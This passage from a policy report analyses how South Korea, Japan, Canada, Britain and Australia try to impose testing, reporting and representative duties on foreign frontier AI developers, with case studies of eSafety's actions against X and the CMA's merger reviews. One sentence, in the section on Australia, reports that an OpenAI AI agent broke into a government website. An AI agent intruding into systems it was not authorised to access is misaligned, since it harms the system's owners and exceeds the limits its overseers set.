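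A state that copies the EU's and California's rules has to choose between their different definitions of a serious incident or ask companies for two kinds of report. It may also copy gaps in those rules. Research cited by Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses, which are often the most useful warnings.

A state that lacks the power to investigate a developer could also prompt a regulator that has it. Iradukunda suggests that countries keep databases of serious incidents, sorted by the code's categories of harm, and share them with the AI Office, which can demand answers from the developer. She also warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda, and the AI Office is already short of staff.

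### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht thinks that using middle-power regulation to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now counterproductive. He calls it marginal because even the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and he considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. As early as January 2025, he wrote that the size of the European market had begun to fail as a way to make technology companies accept costly rules. He doesn't think international agreements solve the problem either, because the US government regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He calls the policy counterproductive because it brings Washington in on the developers' side. He would rather middle powers regulated how people use AI, and gained leverage by supplying things that AI-driven growth will need, such as industrial data, robotics and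 factory capacity.

Some of this has turned out to be wrong. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the AI Office used them within three weeks. But the office has not yet fined a developer or restricted a model, so Leicht may still be right about the politics.

Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have already mostly done what Leicht recommends. The great majority of their rules apply to the use of AI, in areas such as public administration, online platforms and finance. None of Britain's twelve binding provisions that bear on general-purpose AI imposes a duty on the company that provides the model. This describes current law fairly, but it doesn't show that Leicht would be wrong about a law that did apply to the model itself.

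Rules on use come too late for some dangers. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a rule against making one will not deter someone who intends to. A government needs to know about that capability before the model goes on sale, and it can find out by testing the model, without dictating how anyone trains it. Britain, Japan and Canada already test models with the agreement of developers, who can withdraw it. Making such tests a condition of sale would give the government a right to carry them out.

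Leicht's point about Washington would still apply to a compulsory test, at least one that can delay a launch, but it is much weaker against a demand for a copy of the safety report that Anthropic already sends to Brussels.

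## Writing duties for foreign AI providers: Korea, Japan and Canada

A government that wants the right to test a model or see a safety report has to write that right into law. The law must specify which foreign companies it covers, what they must do, who answers for them in the country and what happens if they refuse. Of the five mid-sized states, only South Korea has passed an AI statute that covers all four. Japan's statute has no penalties, Canada's bill never became law, and Britain and Australia have so far only announced plans.

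### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that the Act covers a company with no office or server in Korea if it offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users. The duties fall on "AI business operators", which IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines as any entity in a business related to the AI industry. That includes both developers and the companies that use their models.

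Most foreign companies will encounter the labelling duties first. They must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and label images, video and audio that people could mistake for real. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, companies can meet the duty for a chatbot with an on-screen notice or logo, but material that users can download or share needs a clearer label.

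Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas of use, including drinking water, nuclear safety, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. Operators in these areas need a risk management plan, human oversight and records of what they have done. A general chatbot is not on the list, but a bank that uses one to judge loan applications might be covered. It is less clear what duties the chatbot's developer would then have. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a Korean lawyer complains that the Act does not make clear who has which duty and lacks an adequate procedure for assigning blame when an AI agent causes an accident.

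The safety duties come closest to regulating frontier development. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and send the results to the science minister. But ZDNet Korea reports that these duties apply only to a system that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology, and threatens broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold can therefore still argue that the model fails one of the other conditions.

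The Act also leaves out provisions that a government worried about frontier AI would probably want. Schwab and colleagues found that it names no catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons, and creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a draft notice from the science ministry would add incident management and reporting deadlines for models above the threshold. In mid-2026 the ministry was still consulting on a notice for these models.

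### A US developer under the Korean thresholds

A foreign AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of four tests. The table shows how these tests apply to Anthropic, using its 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion. It also includes the computing threshold for the safety duties.

| Test | Threshold | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $660 million) | Meets it about seven times over |
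| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) | Meets it about 700 times over |
| Average daily users in Korea, last three months of the year | 1 million | Unknown, but one test is enough |
| A past fine for defying an order from the ministry | Any | Unlikely during the grace period |
| Computing used in training, for the safety duties | 10^26 operations, plus the two other conditions | Probably meets it with its newest models |

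IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* claims that the revenue and user tests exempt all but the largest technology companies. The AI revenue test makes that doubtful, because a start-up with $7 million in AI sales would have to appoint a representative even if only a few of its customers were Korean.

Korea's penalties are tiny. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $21,000, which is less than 0.0005 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If Korea supplies about 1 per cent of the company's sales, as estimated earlier, Anthropic earns the amount of the fine from customers there in about four hours. The maximum EU fine, at 3 per cent of turnover, would be more than 6,000 times larger.

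Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that the ministry can fine a company for breaking the rules on high-impact AI only if the company ignores a corrective order. The ministry needs no such order to fine a company for failing to appoint a representative, but the decree sets that fine at a flat 20 million won. 이 regards the flat rate as strict, because most Korean fines start lower and rise with each offence. Under a flat rate, though, a third offence costs no more than the first, and a company would probably spend more on the representative than on the fine.

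The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, but the fine for disobeying is again at most 30 million won. Even if the ministry could impose that fine every day for a year, the total would be under $8 million, while Anthropic would lose roughly $400 million a year in profit by leaving Korea. The order would work only if the company chose to obey it or the government had some other legal means of blocking the service.

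The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine companies unless there is serious harm, such as a death or a violation of human rights. An official told Son, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, that the duties already apply and the ministry has deferred only the punishments.

### Why companies hesitate to appoint a representative

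A domestic representative gives the government somebody to question. The representative submits the company's safety results, asks the ministry whether a product counts as high-impact and helps keep the compliance documents accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the company's.

By August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company to have completed the process, according to ZDNet Korea. It named its Korean subsidiary and listed a legal executive at its headquarters as the responsible person. Google had filed an application that needed more work, and OpenAI had not finished filing. The ministry planned to meet the foreign companies before the end of the year to ask what was delaying them.

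The size of the fine is only part of the explanation. Korean officials told Son that companies worry less about the penalty than about how compliance might affect their contracts and their position under international law, and that they are still working out how much authority a representative should have. ZDNet Korea reports that the companies saw no urgency because they were already talking to the ministry through other channels. Some may also be waiting to see whether parliament passes a May 2026 bill that would require them to appoint their Korean subsidiary, if they have one, as their representative and to keep a named person reachable at all times.

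Korea has good reason to want that change. Older laws on privacy and telecommunications already required large foreign platforms to have representatives, but several companies met the requirement in name only. Asia Business Daily's *The Task Left by Meta and Google Controversy* reports that seven civic groups found the Seoul office of Meta's representative closed when they went there in 2022 to deliver a letter about the company's privacy policy. In 2025 the privacy regulator identified sixteen foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had Korean subsidiaries but had appointed a law firm or another company as their representative instead.

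OpenAI has since fixed this under the privacy law by updating its Korean privacy policy on 1 April 2026, a day before a firm deadline, but it left a similar duty under the AI Basic Act undone. The privacy change was easier, since OpenAI already had a representative and did not need to file anything with a ministry. Still, the difference suggests that the AI Basic Act's grace period explains much of the delay.

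Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that Korea's Fair Trade Commission will also require Apple, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and other large platforms to appoint representatives under consumer law by 21 January 2027. Companies that miss this deadline may face immediate investigation. A foreign developer could soon have separate representatives for privacy, consumer complaints and AI. Letting one office do all three jobs would be simpler, provided it had the authority to answer for the company.

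### Japan: cooperation without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, obliges companies to cooperate with government policy on AI but sets no fines for those that refuse. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give the companies guidance or advice. Ministers have also said they could publish the names of the worst offenders.

The government wanted Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI, and it thought existing laws, such as copyright and privacy law, could deal with most harms. It also had reason to expect that companies would follow guidance. The Japanese expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed gave the example of the national-security screening of telecommunications suppliers, which the government issued as guidance. It did not name a target, but everybody understood whom it meant.

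A company follows such guidance because it expects to need the ministry again, for a licence, a contract or a favourable reading of another rule. Japanese telecommunications companies are always in that position, but a San Francisco developer that sells subscriptions over the internet is not, unless it also wants government customers. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI uses suppliers' interest in government contracts as leverage. Suppliers have to complete check sheets on testing, and the buyer verifies the system before release and after any major update to the model.

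Japan has tried informal pressure on foreign developers. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing the copyright of Japanese anime and games. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control over their characters, so the request was probably only part of the reason for any changes it made. In January 2026 the government questioned X about sexual images people were making with its chatbot Grok, and the responsible minister said legal measures were possible if the company did not improve its safeguards. Several other governments were pressing X over the same images, so Japan's influence is again hard to isolate. Both companies faced public scandals well beyond Japan, so neither case shows that a foreign developer would accept guidance that cost it money and that nobody else was asking for.

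### Canada: a failed bill and a successful threat

Canada once planned much heavier penalties than Korea's. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, would have regulated high-impact AI systems. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater. For Anthropic, 5 per cent of 2025 revenue would be about $230 million, more than ten thousand times the Korean maximum. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

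No general AI statute has replaced it. In its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", the Canadian government promises to expand the national safety institute, now called Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada also has a voluntary code, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that it has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect economy-wide regulation, since the government's priority is to turn Canadian research into commercial products.

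Canadian ministers had no AI law to rely on after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, and could only threaten to write one. Even so, OpenAI promised police contacts and cooperation on referral criteria within two days of meeting them. In Korea, by contrast, OpenAI had still not completed its filing for a representative more than six months after a statute required one.

The difference is partly that the Canadian request came after eight deaths and amid worldwide press coverage. But OpenAI was also giving up less, because a police contact passes on information, while a Korean representative can make the company legally responsible for a mistake.

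OpenAI's promises also fall well short of a legal duty to report. Schwab and colleagues argue that regulators can enforce such a duty only if it has somebody to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. In Canada, the police can receive the report and the referral criteria define the trigger, though OpenAI still decides when a conversation meets them. The promises include no deadline or penalty. If the company misses another dangerous user, ministers can do little except summon it again.

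A law could add both, but Parliament would have trouble defining when a company must report a user to the police. OpenAI's old test of target, means and timing was too narrow, since few people planning a murder will be so specific. A much looser rule could flood the police with reports about novelists and angry teenagers. It would also encourage companies to report anything doubtful, because they could be fined for failing to report but not for a false alarm. Canada might do better to require companies to have a referral procedure, record their decisions and let a regulator inspect a sample. That would provide some outside check on OpenAI's judgement without asking the police to read thousands of chats.

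### Plans in Britain and Australia

Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 promising to regulate the most powerful AI models, and Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not done so by mid-2025. Little had changed by July 2026. Britain's only binding rules on general-purpose AI were in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and the AI Security Institute still had no statutory mandate.

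Australia has moved further towards a market-access condition. In November 2026 its government announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluation and incident reporting from frontier developers that want to do business there, with a new regulator to oversee them. In September, OpenAI had told the government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and a government review found that the company had not disclosed enough. According to ZDNet Korea, the government has not decided exactly which companies the law will cover or when it will take effect. The planned evaluation duty would go beyond anything Korea, Japan or Canada now requires, but it is unclear from the announcement whether a company that failed an evaluation would have to withdraw its model.

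### How much of this is binding anywhere

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. Between June and July 2026 they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions that bear on general-purpose AI. The search covered four topics: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. They used an AI model to help extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

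They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and Korea 8, while Japan had none.

These figures are a poor measure of how strict each country is. The researchers counted at most one provision for most sections of a document, so a long law can score higher than a short one that demands more. They excluded national security, where some of the most important rules on AI may be secret. They also coded what the documents require, not what companies do, which makes Japan look weaker than it may be in practice.

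Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are binding, and only four of those require an evaluation. Ninety allow the company or agency to assess itself. Many name a type of test without specifying what result would count as a pass.

The paper contradicts itself on the most important point, whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. According to its abstract, none does, but its section on evaluation counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. The abstract looks more accurate, because the official list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) gives Article 30 the title "Support for verification and certification", which sounds more like help for companies than an order to them. Korea's safety duties under Article 32 are a stronger counterexample, because a developer can hardly assess the risks of a frontier model without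 testing it. But the developer does that testing itself, and the article gives no outsider a right to repeat it.

### Weak leverage or a deliberate choice

One possible explanation for these countries' weak duties is that they know they could not enforce strong ones, which would fit with Leicht's scepticism about middle-power regulation. Companies do press for weaker rules, and CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, objected to the transparency and impact assessment duties in Korea's draft decree.

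For Korea, though, the evidence points more towards a choice. IAPP describes the Act as "carefully engineered to shield corporations from any meaningful burden". Its stated purposes include national competitiveness, and seventeen of its articles cover research and industry, while ten cover ethics and trust. The ministry itself speaks of "minimum regulation". Korea also has its own AI companies to protect, and the low fines apply to them too.

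Korea has been willing to fine large American companies under other laws. In 2022 its privacy regulator fined Google 69.2 billion won and Meta 30.8 billion won over their use of personal data for advertising. Google's fine was more than two thousand times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. Both companies stayed in Korea. The legislature could have used the privacy law as a model for large fines on AI developers, but it did not.

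The low fines for Korean companies do not fully settle the matter, because a country with little leverage over foreign companies can end up with weak rules for all companies. Trade agreements make it hard to treat American companies worse than domestic ones, and a country that cannot enforce strict rules on foreign companies would handicap its own industry by enforcing them only on domestic ones. Korean ministers could have reasoned this way without saying so.

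Four poorer countries, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, have drafted bills that would impose stricter duties on developers than anything in force in the five mid-sized states. Kenya surely has less leverage over OpenAI than Japan does, so leverage alone can't explain who writes strict rules. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries with bigger AI industries regulate less, which would support the idea that Japan and Korea are protecting investment. But the comparison is weak evidence, because all four bills remain drafts and a government can easily propose a duty that it may never have to enforce.

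The evidence from Britain and Canada is more mixed. Canada proposed fines of 5 per cent of revenue in 2022, before frontier AI mattered much to its economy or to Washington, but now gives priority to commercial growth. Britain promised a law, then delayed it while seeking AI investment. Wanting investment weakens both governments' leverage, because a minister who hopes a developer will build a data centre is less free to threaten it. Korea has the same difficulty with OpenAI. The company signed an agreement with the science ministry in October 2025 on training, data centres and the use of AI in government, and the ministry is now asking OpenAI to obey a law that the company has been slow to follow.

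If these laws are weak mostly by choice, governments can strengthen them without having larger markets. Korea could end the grace period, set the fine as a share of revenue instead of a fixed amount, and give its safety institute the right to test models. Refusing to comply would then be expensive for a developer that wanted to stay in the market, but the ministry would still need a way to collect the fine if the company kept its money and staff abroad.

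## Enforcing orders against companies abroad: Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia has tried several times to make foreign technology companies obey orders and pay fines. Its eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, regulates online harm under the Online Safety Act 2021. Her office, eSafety, has had some success with orders that apply only within Australia, but when it tried to control what people in other countries could see, an Australian judge refused to help.

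### The Commissioner's powers

The Act applies to conduct outside Australia, so a company can have duties under it without an office there. eSafety's *Online Content Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) and its *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024) explain the main powers.

| Power | Who receives it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removal notice | A platform, website or hosting company | Take all reasonable steps to remove illegal material, normally within 24 hours |
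| Link deletion notice | A search engine | Stop linking to the material |
| App removal notice | An app store | Remove an app that gives access to the material |
| Reporting notice | A platform, messaging service or website | Explain how it meets the government's safety expectations |
| Industry code or standard | Eight sections of the online industry | Meet minimum safety measures |
| Federal Court order | A platform or internet provider | Stop supplying the service in Australia |

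eSafety can turn to search engines and app stores only after somebody has ignored a removal notice. It regards a court order to stop a service as a last resort, and can apply for one only if the company has broken the rules at least twice in a year and the service poses a significant risk to the community.

The reporting power is unusual because companies have to answer questions about whether they meet the safety expectations, even though they don't have to meet them. A government that hasn't decided how safe an AI model should be could use the same method to find out what developers are doing.

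A company that ignores a notice can be fined up to roughly A$800,000, and one that breaks a code or standard can now be fined A$54.6 million. If Australia accounts for about 1 per cent of Anthropic's sales, as estimated earlier, the smaller fine equals about six hours of the company's Australian sales and the larger one a little over two weeks.

### The stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread online, and eSafety asked the large platforms to take it down. Meta and Reddit completely removed the copies eSafety had identified, according to its *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X did not, and the next day eSafety sent it a removal notice listing 65 posts.

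X agreed to geoblock the posts, which hid them from anyone with an Australian internet address. eSafety objected that Australians could still see them through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. It asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide. Justice Kennett granted a temporary injunction on 22 April, at an urgent hearing for which X's lawyer had only just received the papers. On 13 May, after hearing both sides, he refused to extend it.

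Kennett's reasons in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) depend on the phrase "all reasonable steps". Under the Act, a platform has removed material only when no user in Australia can reach it. Kennett agreed with eSafety that this includes people in Australia who use a VPN, so X's geoblock had not fully removed the posts. But a removal notice requires only the steps that are reasonable to require of the company, and he thought that what is reasonable depends on cost, technical difficulty, the time allowed and other people's interests.

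Kennett had no doubt that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts everywhere, and doing so would have broken no American law. But he did not think Australia could require it. Courts presume that a parliament does not intend to govern matters that belong to another country, a principle known as the comity of nations. On eSafety's reading, an Australian official could decide what people in Brazil or Japan could see on a platform run from the United States. Kennett said Parliament would have to state such an intention clearly, and the clause extending the Act to conduct abroad was not enough.

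Experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce the injunction. Kennett took this as a sign of the trouble a worldwide order would cause between countries. It was also part of his second reason for refusing the order, which applied even if eSafety had a good case on the wording of the Act. Courts hesitate to make orders they cannot enforce, because doing so makes people lose respect for them. The order would also have affected millions of users with no connection to Australia, and people could still find the video on other sites.

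This provisional ruling by one judge does not establish that a geoblock is always enough. eSafety asked only for remedies that would have applied worldwide, so Kennett did not have to consider any option between a geoblock and a worldwide remedy. An AI developer often knows a customer's billing address or phone number as well as their internet address. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to block Australian accounts wherever they appear to connect from, which would block many VPN users and hardly affect anyone abroad.

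eSafety dropped the case on 5 June 2024, days after the court had allowed two American digital rights groups to intervene, InnovationAus' *eSafety Commissioner ditches legal fight with X* reports. Inman Grant said that she had weighed several considerations, including the number of cases she was fighting. The two sides later settled X's separate challenge to the removal notice, so no court or tribunal ever decided whether the notice was valid. Parliament could still authorise worldwide removal in clear words. That would answer the argument about the meaning of the Act, but it would not make an American court enforce the order.

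### Orders that stayed within Australia

eSafety did better when it only asked X for information. In February 2023 it sent Twitter, as X was then called, 31 questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The company left some unanswered and answered others incompletely, then supplied the missing details five weeks after the deadline. It also argued that it did not have to answer at all, because Twitter had merged into a new company, X Corp, after receiving the notice. X lost that argument in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025.

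In May 2026 X admitted the breach and agreed to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) gives the maximum fine as A$687,500. The judge thought a penalty near the maximum would be a deterrent and not just a cost of doing business. That seems doubtful for a company of X's size, especially since the penalty took three years to impose. But eSafety got the answers it wanted without needing an American court.

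X had less reason to resist this order than the one about the video, because answering the questions changed nothing for users elsewhere and X wanted to keep operating in Australia. The messaging company Telegram also challenged a reporting notice, arguing that it did not provide the service, but later dropped the case.

An order confined to Australia can still fail if the law is badly drafted. In August 2026 X won a ruling that eSafety's standard for messaging services does not apply to it. The Federal Court of Australia held in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026) that a platform that counts as a social media service under the Act cannot also count as a messaging service. This could matter for AI because a single chatbot may search the web, generate images and host group conversations, and its developer could spend years arguing about which rules apply.

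eSafety's next large test is a case it brought against Telegram in July 2026 for allegedly failing to remove terrorist videos. The maximum fine is A$54.6 million. If Telegram loses and refuses to pay, the outcome could be a ban, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia's online watchdog is taking messaging app Telegram to court*.

### The under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety lists ten platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X. This requirement burdens platforms much more than a questionnaire does, because they lose users, but it applies only in Australia.

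The platforms responded quickly. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) reports that they removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. They had removed another 310,000 by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

The effect on children was much smaller. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) describes a March and April 2026 survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, in which 42.1 per cent had an account on a restricted platform, down from 52.4 per cent before the ban. The share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell from almost 86 per cent to 81.5 per cent. Australia has about two million children of that age, so many of the 4.7 million accounts must have been spare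 or unused. Children can watch videos on some platforms without logging in, which the law does not prevent.

eSafety found that most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones, mainly because the platforms' age checks were ineffective. eSafety's *Early days* (2026) cautions that the survey covers only the first three months and does not assess whether any platform broke the law. The law requires reasonable steps, so a platform could comply even if some children got through.

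In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-year. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that in June the government announced it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand documents from app stores and age-check companies as well. Meta's worldwide revenue reaches that amount in about three hours. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) reports that in October the Commissioner was still preparing cases against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In November the High Court began hearing challenges to the age ban itself, the first brought by the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group.

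The threat of a fine made the largest platforms delete millions of accounts, but it did not make them keep most children out. An AI developer could respond to a safety rule in the same way, by taking the visible steps and doing the difficult part badly, so a regulator would need to measure the results independently, as eSafety did with its survey.

### Codes that reach AI companies

Australia has extended its codes to AI. Since March 2026, they have required companies that run AI companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. In October 2025, eSafety sent reporting notices to four of these companies, including Character.AI.

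The clearest withdrawal was by a British company that ran some of the most popular "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned the company that Australians were using its services to make sexual images of schoolchildren, and in November the company blocked Australian users. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, responded to eSafety's concerns by changing its terms of service. Users anywhere in the world who upload models must now take steps to prevent their misuse. eSafety got this change by asking, after it had failed to get a worldwide change from X in court.

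Neither company is a frontier developer, and the nudify company's departure was what eSafety wanted. But if OpenAI blocked Australian users instead of testing its models, the government would have failed. A draft bill published in September 2026 would let eSafety act directly against apps and websites designed mainly to make fake nudes by ordering their removal.

### Equustek and 4chan

Canada's courts have been more willing than Australia's to make worldwide orders. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor called Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders and left the province, but kept selling online. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's web pages from its search results, but only on the Canadian version of its search engine. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an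 order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. The court said the concern about comity was theoretical, since most countries protect intellectual property, and that Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would break another country's law.

Google went to a federal court in California instead. Later that year, the court ruled that American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content, and blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to cancel the order. The judge refused in 2018 because the American ruling did not forbid Google from removing the sites. The order therefore still bound Google in Canada, where it had a large business to protect.

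Ofcom has had less success with 4chan, which says it has no staff or assets in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in Washington, and its lawyers said it would not pay the fine. The requests were much like the one X eventually met in Australia, but 4chan had little British business to lose. Ofcom's remaining option was therefore to act against the companies that connect the site to British users and advertisers.

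### What a regulator can reach

American courts generally will not collect a foreign government's fine, so if a company refuses to pay, the government has to find assets within its own territory. It can seize money in a local bank account, or ask a court to make local customers hand over what they owe the company. This would work better against Anthropic than against 4chan, because Anthropic sells mainly to large businesses that pay regular bills. Local staff also make enforcement easier because a regulator can question them and deliver documents to them, but strict personal penalties would encourage companies to keep their staff elsewhere.

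If a company has no money or staff in the country, the regulator has to act through intermediaries. App stores can remove the company's app, payment firms can stop processing subscriptions and internet providers can block its website, though some users will use a VPN to get around the block. For frontier AI, the most useful intermediaries may be cloud companies. Partners such as Amazon and Google make nearly half of Anthropic's sales, and both have large businesses in Australia. An order to stop selling a model to Australian customers would therefore be hard for them to ignore. The Online Safety Act doesn't give eSafety this power over AI models in general, but the law that Australia announced in November 2026 could.

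The wording of that law will matter as much as the size of its fines. An order to stop training a model in California would face the same problems as eSafety's order to X. A rule banning sales of a model in Australia until an independent evaluator has tested it would apply only to Australian sales, even if the testing took place in California. A developer could refuse the test, but it would lose its Australian customers, and the government would not need an American court to enforce the rule.

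## Using competition law: the British and Canadian authorities

eSafety had to pursue companies that had little reason to cooperate. A competition authority that reviews a merger is better placed, because the companies want something from it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has changed two worldwide deals by American technology companies in this way, and since 2025 it has also been able to write rules for the largest of them. Canada's Competition Bureau has weaker powers, though Parliament strengthened them in 2024.

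### Why one authority can hold up a worldwide deal

A large buyer usually agrees to complete a deal only after the competition authorities in its main markets have approved it. If one of them refuses, the buyer can give up the deal, change it to satisfy the authority, or complete it anyway and leave that country's market. It will normally change the deal if that costs less than either alternative.

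Leaving is expensive because the authority has power over everything the buyer does in the country. A company can escape a rule about one product by withdrawing that product, but to escape a British order about video games, Microsoft would have had to stop selling Windows, Office and cloud services in Britain too. It would also have had to leave before the deal's deadline, and a company can't wind up a national business in a few months. The authority's demands are therefore limited by the value of the deal or of the buyer's whole local business, whichever is smaller.

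### Giphy and Activision

Meta bought Giphy, an American library of short animated images, in 2020 for a reported $400 million. In 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy and fined the company £50.5 million for failing to show that it was keeping the two businesses separate during the inquiry. Meta appealed and won on a procedural point, but the CMA reconsidered the case and ordered the sale again, in October 2022 according to Macfarlanes' *CMA blocks Microsoft’s acquisition of Activision*. Meta sold Giphy the following year for $53 million and stayed in Britain.

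Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard was a much bigger test. Chan (2023) described the deal as the largest in the technology industry's history. The CMA blocked it on 26 April 2023 because it feared that Microsoft would dominate cloud gaming, in which players stream games from remote servers. Microsoft had offered commitments about its behaviour, but the CMA did not think they would keep the market competitive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued CMA Final Report blocking Microsoft/Activision merger*.

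Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the UK's move to block the Activision takeover "probably the darkest day" in the company's four decades in Britain. The Independent's *Microsoft slams UK move blocking Activision takeover as ‘bad day for Britain’* quotes him as saying that the EU was now a better place to start a business that its founder might want to sell. He also urged the British government to "look hard at the role of the CMA" (The National, 2023).

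The EU approved the deal in May in return for licensing promises, and in July an American court refused to stop it. That left the CMA as the main obstacle. Microsoft would have owed Activision at least $3 billion if the deal had collapsed, and the companies had to extend their deadline to October. In August Microsoft offered a new version, in which the French publisher Ubisoft would permanently acquire the streaming rights to Activision's existing games and to any released in the next 15 years. The rights covered Britain and everywhere else outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The CMA approved the new version on 13 October, and the deal closed the same day.

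A British decision had therefore changed who could license games for streaming in the United States and Japan. But the CMA, which had said in April that prohibition was the only effective remedy, accepted a smaller one six months later. Smith's warnings about Britain did not come true, at least for his own company, which announced $30 billion of British investment in 2025.

### Four AI partnerships

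The CMA then looked at four deals between large technology companies and AI developers, and changed none of them. Before it can judge whether a deal harms competition, it has to show that British merger law applies. The law applies only if the deal brings two businesses under common control and is big enough in Britain.

The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy. Above it are de facto control (the ability to decide that policy) and full legal control. The CMA can review a move from one level to the next. At the time of the first three decisions, a deal was big enough for the CMA to review if the target had UK turnover above £70 million or if the two companies together supplied at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK.

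| Deal | Control | Size in Britain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | Yes, through hiring and a licence | Over 25% of chatbot use | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | Too small on both tests | No power to review |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover too low, share not decided | No power to review |
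| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, no increase found | Not decided | No power to review |

Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology without buying the company. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA treated this as a merger because the team's expertise was the core of the business. This closes a loophole that would let companies avoid merger review by hiring a team instead of buying its employer. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and its rivals did not regard it as serious competition.

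The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* found that Anthropic was too small to meet the size tests, so it did not decide whether Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic through its $4 billion investment. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was $41 million, so its UK revenue must have been below the £70 million threshold.

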